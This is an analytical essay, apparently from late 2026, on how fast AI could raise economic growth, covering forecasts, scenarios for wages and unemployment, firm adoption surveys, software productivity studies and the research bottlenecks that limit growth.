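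So far investors have been willing to fund compute ahead of revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November stock market listing at $81 billion, more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of the money for compute therefore depends on expected revenue, and expectations can change faster than sales. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that investors were growing nervous about the sums going into AI.

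The loop can weaken when a new model disappoints customers, as OpenAI's did in the autumn. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) cites reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and a fifth below the company's own target, at least partly because the model was poorly received. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and expected to spend $45 billion more in cash during the year than it took in. One source put its reserves at $130 billion, so it was not short of money. But if a company keeps disappointing its customers, it will eventually have less to spend on its next model, and a rival may have more.

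Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure. A company calculates it by extending its income over a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Two flat months may just be a pause, and OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

These accounts also don't show how much revenue a better model brings in. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that 1 per cent more compute brings in roughly 2 per cent more revenue, which would put the loop far past the threshold. But some of Anthropic's growth came from winning business customers from OpenAI and from many companies buying coding agents for the first time, and neither source of growth can continue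 indefinitely.

The two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $118 billion, less than 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. A company can therefore finance a powerful loop long before economists can detect any effect on national output.

### What double-digit growth would require

Some people in the AI industry expect AI to have an enormous effect on national output, and the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas collected several of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that this decade could see 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 per cent a year.

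Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They call 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than double the recent rate.

They recommend starting with a level: how much richer will the country be in fifteen years? The growth rate then follows from

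annual growth = (final size ÷ starting size)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. The table shows the same calculation for some of the forecasts.

| Annual growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
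| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later for the economy to reach the same size. If the economy grew 2 per cent a year for five years, it would then need to grow about 6 per cent a year to reach twice its starting size by year fifteen, or about 25 per cent a year to reach ten times its starting size.

This is a useful check on casual mentions of 30 per cent growth. It is weaker as an argument against fast growth, because people's sense of a plausible level comes from living in an economy that grows by 2 per cent. A forecaster could also expect 15 per cent growth for one or two years without expecting it to last for thirty years.

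Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary textbook model, 1 per cent more machines and buildings raises output by only about 0.4 per cent, because there are no extra workers to use them. If machines could do all the work, 1 per cent more of them would raise output by 1 per cent, and the growth rate would be

share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

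The result depends heavily on how productive the machines are. Korinek and colleagues assume that American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses 5 per cent of its value each year. With a quarter of output invested, the formula gives annual growth of 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 per cent, so full automation would leave growth about where it is now. Growth would reach about 9 per cent if society invested half of its output, or if each dollar of capital produced twice as much. A computer that replaces an expensive worker might easily produce twice as much per dollar, but an automated house-building firm might not.

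According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth within their period requires five things:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting their money to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
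- AI automates R&D, and technology itself grows explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is a version of the weak-link problem. It could fail even if AI performed very well, because people who got free software and cheap legal advice might spend the savings on houses and nursing. The condition about buyers is easier to overlook. If AI lowers wages and raises profits, output can keep growing only if the owners of capital spend or invest enough to replace the spending that workers can no longer afford.

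Not all five seem necessary. In their review of the theory of growth under advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating R&D would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. If machines were cheap enough, growth might therefore accelerate without explosive progress in technology, though this would probably take longer than fifteen years.

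The conditions also depend on one another, because an AI system that could automate R&D could probably automate much other work and help defend computers. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 17 per cent if they were independent, and higher given this dependence. Moll and Imas do not give probabilities for the separate conditions, and say that the uncertainty is enormous.

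Moll and Andrew Ho have bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they lose $240,000 if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen lose a total of $60,000. At these four-to-one odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak, and only humans count as persons.

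Moll would win this bet even if growth reached 12 per cent, although that would prove his article wrong. The odds are more informative than the outcome. The people betting on explosive growth wanted to win four dollars for each dollar they staked, and Moll, who calls such growth extremely unlikely, agreed to those terms.

*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet with a much later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use rises 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Barnett also argued, with Ege Erdil, that automating ordinary work will be worth more than automating research. A person can therefore doubt the importance of research and still expect explosive growth.

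Other forecasts vary almost as widely. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises American productivity by about 3.5 per cent over a decade, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year. The research organisation RAND simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with autonomous AI agents than with AI restricted to use as a tool. That simulation assumes that people solve the safety problems of autonomous agents. Much of the variation comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, so averaging the forecasts would not produce a better one.

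### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's model is useful for comparing such assumptions because Korinek and colleagues change a few of them at a time. They vary how widely people use AI, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, then calculate the consequences for the United States in 2030. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

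| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | up 0.1 points | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, a rate that would double the economy in about five years. Anthropic thinks this would probably require both recursive self-improvement and quick adoption of AI in office work. Recursive self-improvement is included in the scenario only as a reason to assume very capable AI.

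Average wages rise in all three scenarios, but the change differs greatly between occupations. In the extreme scenario, pay in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in all other occupations is 34 per cent higher, because more output from offices increases the demand for builders, drivers and carers.

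Labour's total income, calculated by multiplying GDP by labour's share, is about $20 trillion in every scenario, even though GDP is more than $10 trillion larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. If something like this happened, AI would shift economic power towards whoever owned the computers and companies, even at growth rates that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

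The split between wages and capital income depends on how easily the economy can add capital, because owners can charge more for capital when it is scarce. Korinek and colleagues assume that it is fairly easy to add, because much of it would be computing hardware that companies can finance on world markets and install in a year or two. The State of AI, which examined the paper's robustness tests, reports that if capital is assumed to be half as easy to add, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls to 21.3 per cent and the average wage ends up 9.2 per cent lower than it would be without AI. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage ends up 1.6 per cent lower. The claim that wages rise on average is therefore much less secure than the claim that capital's share rises.

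Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic says that some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better called a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Their typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth held views in line with the extreme one. These expectations may influence what people study and how they vote, though the public has no special knowledge of AI's future.

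### The American economy in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Moll and Imas call growth in this range massive, but they mean a rate that lasts for years, and a single quarter can be high for many reasons. The government had raised its estimate partly because businesses were investing heavily in AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. The figure is therefore good evidence of how much companies are spending on AI, but very little evidence of what AI does for the companies that use it.

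Output per hour is a better measure of AI's effect on the economy, because it would rise if AI helped people get more done. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1 per cent in the third quarter from a year earlier, which was at the low end of the range for the past two years. Coding agents improved enormously over those two years, so the figure is evidence against a large effect on the whole economy so far, though it can't rule out a small one.

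Any effect on productivity should still be small at this stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, with a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 log units. Multiplying these figures together, and by labour's 60 per cent share, gives a total gain of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, accumulated over several years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. In their model, nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the data for late 2026 would look much the same in each.

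Labour's share has fallen, as it would in all three scenarios. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is narrower than the one behind the 60 per cent in Anthropic's model, partly because it leaves out what the self-employed earn from their own work. It also falls whenever profits or rents grow faster than pay, whatever the cause. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would need to show that it was largest in the industries that use AI most.

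Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

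The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than six months old, and Anthropic did not release its coding agent until almost two years later. Companies had also hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic, so some decline would probably have followed anyway. The gap would also be smaller if the forecast had assumed that white-collar hiring would slow after 2019. AI could still explain why hiring has not recovered. A stronger test would be to compare similar occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do, and check whether the gap between them widened as the models improved.

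These figures are what one would expect from a large investment boom and a technology that has not yet changed most work. They are weak evidence against growth accelerating later.

### Why the speed of change has its own costs

Economies have absorbed very large changes in work when those changes were gradual enough. Workers who leave a shrinking occupation have to find jobs in growing ones, and employers there have to create those jobs. If workers leave faster than other employers hire them, unemployment rises.

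Suppose AI eliminates five million office jobs and other employers can create one million additional jobs a year. If the office jobs disappear evenly over ten years, half a million people need new work each year, and all of them can find it. If the same jobs disappear evenly over two years, three million people are still out of work when the cuts end. It takes three more years to absorb them, and by then the country has lost 7.5 million person-years of work. Both cases end with the same number of jobs and roughly the same level of output.

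Changing occupation is also harder than the example implies. Korinek and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2019, only 19 per cent of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work found it outside those occupations. The share was about 10 per cent for managers and professionals and 28 per cent for sales and office workers. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation. A software engineer who becomes an electrician may eventually earn a good wage, but first has to complete the training, possibly with a mortgage based on the old salary.

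Wages adjust slowly, which adds to the problem. Employers usually review pay about once a year and rarely cut it, so when the value of someone's work falls suddenly, they are more likely to eliminate the job than to cut the pay. When the value falls more slowly, inflation and smaller pay rises can lower real pay over several years, with fewer dismissals.

Slower change also hurts people, but different ones. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, about 0.63 per cent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, or about 7 per cent a year. Employers can cut this workforce by up to that much each year without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the people who leave. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment is only about 4 per cent lower by 2030, so ordinary departures could account for the whole reduction. The burden would then fall on new graduates and people trying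 to return to work, which matches the Burning Glass Institute's description of the missing jobs.

A country could therefore have unremarkable growth while one group of workers has a very bad few years. GDP adds up everyone's gains and losses, and one kind of work can decline quickly while pay rises in another. Faster AI research makes this more likely if it shortens the time between a model that helps with an occupation's work and one that can do most of it.

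Anthropic's model probably understates the damage. It assumes displaced workers earn the full wage of their new occupation as soon as they find a job, although the evidence on earnings suggests they usually start with less. It also leaves out the effect of unemployment on spending. People who lose good salaries buy less, which can lead to more job losses and give firms less reason to invest, and that would slow the growth that was supposed to create the new jobs.

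## How fast organisations put AI to use

How quickly AI changes an occupation depends on both the models and employers, who can take years to adopt a technology that already works. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 1.4 per cent of all tasks, a tenth of those it could affect. That figure would rise to 2.8 per cent if better models doubled the number of tasks AI could affect, but to 7 per cent if employers instead used today's models for half of the tasks they can already affect.

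### Why each stage has its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow, based on a theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces a new method or capability, innovation turns it into products, and diffusion brings the products into ordinary use. They divide diffusion into early adoption, when individuals work out what a product is good for, and adaptation, when organisations, industries and sometimes laws change to suit it. The table follows Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

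| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Software written for each customer | Economic statistics | Organisational change, laws and norms |

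Different people set the pace at each stage of putting AI to use. Faster AI research directly speeds up only invention, where researchers and their computers set the pace. Product developers then have to make the model reliable. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent. A model can therefore do well in a demonstration long before a business can depend on it.

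Adaptation usually takes longest. Narayanan gave the example of business software in an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. A software company now writes one program and sells it to thousands of clients, who adjust their work to fit it. If AI could write the program from a short description, it would make more sense to write a different one for each client, or even each team. But this would change what software companies sell and what their clients expect from them. Narayanan thinks the change will take decades and that its pace has little to do with how fast AI improves. The example is a good reason to expect adaptation to lag behind invention, but the estimate of decades is only a judgement.

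Slow adoption can also hold back innovation, as Reed argued. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

### What a firm has to change

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to assess loan applications from small businesses. The agent needs the applicant's accounts, the bank's records and the results of past loans. The bank may keep these in separate systems, some decades old, with different rules about who may see what. Its staff have to connect the systems and decide what the agent is allowed to read.

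The workflow has to change too. A loan application might take ten working days, with an analyst working on it for one. For the other nine, the bank is waiting for documents, a valuation and a weekly committee meeting. An AI agent that does the analysis in a minute would cut the ten days to nine. To get down to two, the bank would have to collect documents differently and let someone approve loans between meetings.

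Someone also has to check the agent's work, because the bank is liable for bad decisions. If an analyst rereads every file, the bank saves little, so it has to choose which decisions to sample and how many errors it can accept. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons doctors don't hand their decisions to a chatbot. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

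The bank's analysts need training and new duties, and they have little reason to help the agent succeed if they may lose their jobs to it. Customers also have to accept the change, and some will want to talk to a person after a refusal. Even an upgrade can upset users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4, many complained about losing its personality, which Narayanan described to O'Reilly as "a whole new switching cost".

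None of these changes has to take decades, but some have to wait for others. The bank can't safely reduce its checks until it has a record of the agent's mistakes, and it can't collect that record until the agent has the bank's data. The delay can be far longer when many organisations have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

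### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case of such a delay is the switch from steam to electricity in factories. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in Manhattan in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew exceptionally fast during the 1920s, some forty years after the station opened.

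In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners placed machines according to how much power each needed, often on several floors so that the shafts could be short. Most of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

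The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, put them all on one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and managers who knew how to plan them. An owner with a good steam engine often had reason to wait until it wore out before switching to electricity.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that computers were going through the same process, which would explain why they had not yet done much for productivity. A business that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in a similar position to the factory with one big motor. But forty years is probably much too long an estimate for AI, at least for office work. Much of that time went on building power stations and making electricity cheaper, whereas most businesses already have computers and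 internet connections, so they can try a new model on the day of its release.

### From written code to released software

AI is further ahead in software than in most other work, but even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing and managing code. They used Microsoft's records and traces in public projects to find out when each developer first used an AI tool. They matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 almost any active developer might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

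Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes as a "commit". They collect commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to approve and merge into a project. From time to time they package the project as a release that people can install. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, first for the autocomplete tools of 2022 and then for those tools and newer coding agents combined.

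| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | All tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The formula column applies the weak-link idea to successive stages of one product. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and people put the same effort into the next stage, output there rises by a factor of

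(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that 1 per cent more output from one stage initially raises output at the next by 0.75 per cent. The exponent of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for reviewing and assembling it. Demirer and colleagues chose both numbers to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not independent evidence for the formula. The formula still helps explain why a tool that more than tripled code output added only a tenth to releases. It implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent.

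Coding agents do better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages. Some can prepare a whole pull request by themselves. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the loss between stages to shrink as AI takes over more of them.

So far, though, the growth in new software has not led people to use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase in any of the app stores studied. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try them. The study leaves out most software that businesses write for themselves, which can be valuable with only twenty users.

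*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company in more detail. The company sold software to other businesses and did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

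The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and their typical size nearly doubled. The order itself made little immediate difference. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, people who were already becoming more productive may also have chosen to use AI more.

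He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling in output reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. The extra output also cost money. Average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

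Merged code could double while releases rose 30 per cent because merging comes before release. The two studies' results are fairly close when compared at the same stage. Demirer and colleagues found a 150 per cent rise in pull requests from all the tools combined, while the company's rise was between 50 and 110 per cent. Part of the difference is probably that many people on GitHub write code only occasionally, and the least active developers gained most in Demirer and colleagues' data.

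The study by He and colleagues did not measure how much of the new code customers used. A company that sells software over the internet can release merged code within hours, so it may lose little between merging and release. Its losses could come later if customers ignore the new features.

The company also shows how a firm can change its checks when they become a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is little evidence about problems that take years to appear.

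This company may have gone unusually far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, but human review still generally fell as signs of automation increased.

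### How many firms and workers use AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains how three different survey figures for US AI use in late 2025 can all be right. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, but about 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that did, because most firms are very small and large firms, which employ more people, adopt AI more often. About 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI at work.

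The gap between these figures also reflects the difference between having access to AI and using it. The table lists Allen's figures in order and adds one from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a survey from November 2025 to January 2026.

| | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| Some use | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
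| Regular use | Workers who use it daily | 12% |
| Signs of reorganisation | Firms using AI in four or more business functions | about 8% |

The last figure is a rough guide at best, because it counts firms instead of workers, and a firm can use AI in sales, strategy, computing and accounts without reorganising any of them. The Census paper found that 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks people were already doing, and that 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it. No survey measures reorganisation directly, although the history of electric motors suggests that it matters most.

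*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted over the same months. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Central banks helped run the surveys and recruited most of the executives without paying them, so the answers are probably more careful than those in a typical online poll.

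The lack of an effect is unsurprising given how little people used AI. Executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) gives 1.8 hours for American employees, or 4.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what employees got done in those hours, their output would rise by only 4.5 per cent, and a more realistic gain would be hard to notice among ordinary changes in sales. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports another survey of executives, found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, though firms were moving away from routine clerical jobs.

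These surveys cover a period before most firms could have used the agents of 2026. More recent figures are moderately higher. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17 and 20 per cent of firms from December 2025 to early May 2026. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that by 9 August, use ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

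### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

The most common objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and three years after its release two in five American workers were using generative AI at work. Programmers have adopted it faster still. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that other countries were catching up. Coding agents became common only in the first half of 2025, yet *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of them in 16 to 23 per cent of 129,134 software projects.

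Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how long they use it and for what. They also think it is unfair to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of other apps, because social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, while ChatGPT was useful immediately. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. They accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

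Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for slow adoption is about reasoning models. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first one, fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users used such a model on any given day. But OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason, and by their own account use rose dramatically. The change in the product spared people years of learning a new habit. Some slow adoption is therefore due to faults in the product, which a company can fix quickly.

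Access to AI and casual use of it have clearly spread very fast. Outside software, the evidence that organisations are quickly reorganising their work around AI is much weaker. Reorganisation was also the slowest stage for earlier technologies.

### Agents that do the integration themselves

A more serious reply is that a capable agent, unlike an electric motor, can help a firm adapt to using it. An agent could use a bank's old systems through the same screens as its staff, write software to connect those systems, draft new procedures and check other agents' work. If so, better models would make adoption faster as well as more worthwhile.

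Evidence from software gives this some support. At the company that doubled its output, automated reviewers took over much of the checking within months, and by the end the company accepted some code changes without human approval. This substantial reorganisation took less than a year. But the company was well suited to it, with skilled staff, generous budgets and a single executive who could change the rules.

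Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in code projects begun since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, an effect too small for He and colleagues to distinguish from zero. Banks, hospitals and governments depend heavily on old software, so agents may be least helpful to the organisations that find AI hardest to integrate. OpenAI has also been sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that its models could not do all of the integration by themselves, at least in 2025.

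An AI agent can do technical work much more easily than it can get permission. It can write the code to connect to a hospital's patient records in an afternoon, but the hospital still has to decide whether to allow the connection. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, compliance and old systems among the obstacles that better models do not remove. The essay accepts that AI might find ways around some of them, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines. But those companies still needed years of trial and regulatory work to change their industry.

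The evidence on whether better models have sped up adoption is mixed. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a much better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This is good evidence that a better model quickly helps people who already use AI.

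He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. This evidence is limited because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. Their method also can't detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month, such as better automated review.

Firms in general show little sign of adopting AI faster. The share of American firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Between mid-December and early May it rose at most from 17 to 20 per cent, an annual rate of about 53 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI released much better models during those months, though firms may take several months to react to a better model. The two rates are also not strictly comparable, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Even with these caveats, a large acceleration should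 have been visible.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. An agent that could do nearly everything a bank's staff do would be much easier to adopt than today's products, because it could take over a whole job without anyone redesigning the work around it. The bank would then mainly need permission to use the agent and trust in it, both of which depend on the agent's record as well as its ability.

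### New firms in place of slow ones

AI use can spread even if existing organisations are slow to change, because faster ones can replace them. A new firm could use AI agents for almost all of its work from the start, with no old systems to connect and no staff to retrain. If it charged half as much as its rivals, customers might move to it long before those rivals had finished reorganising. New factories had a similar advantage over old ones when industry adopted electric motors, because their owners could design the building around the machines.

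Some evidence points this way. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. Allen cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, and notes that the smallest firms use AI more than their size alone would predict. But large firms still use it most, and a firm that uses AI is very different from one run by AI. None of these surveys identifies firms run by AI or measures how many customers they have taken from other firms.

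App stores are the closest thing to a test, because anyone can enter and customers can switch at no cost. AI led to a wave of new apps, but most attracted almost no users. It had cut the cost of making an app, but not the cost of finding customers. A new bank would have a harder time, since it needs a licence, capital and depositors who trust it. An established bank could also buy the new one or copy its methods.

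Even successful newcomers take time to replace an industry's existing firms. If AI-run firms had 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would pass half of the market in the sixth year. That is much faster than the electrification of factories, but slow compared with a laboratory that does years of research in months. Their share could double faster in translation or bookkeeping, where a firm needs little more than computers and customers can switch in a day.

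*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* goes a step further with a thought experiment in which AI-run firms trade mainly with one another. Someone asks an AI system for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system hires a second to build a data centre, the second hires a third to mine copper, and a fourth builds a power plant for the mine. Nearly all of this activity could go ahead without waiting for human customers to change their habits. No existing firms work like this. Such firms would avoid many of the delays inside organisations, but the mine and the power plant would still need land, permits and time to build.

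## Physical and political limits

The mine and the power plant in that thought experiment would take time to build even with perfect plans. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a way to measure how much such delays matter. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology. How many years of progress at the old pace would those fields then make each calendar year? Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but aren't very worried about it, would give a low number.

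### Research that has to happen in order

A company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many goods, but a second identical research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries, which adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models of automated research account for only part of this problem. In these models, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but enough researchers could still make progress at any speed.

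Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to become more productive. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind "parallelization technology" and treats them as a separate input:

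useful research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can usefully run at once)

Suppose AI multiplies the available research effort by ten each year. If better tools also raise the amount of effort that can be used tenfold, the limit on usable effort never matters. If they raise it only fivefold, but still faster than technology as a whole improves, an explosion can still happen more slowly. If the tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than continually.

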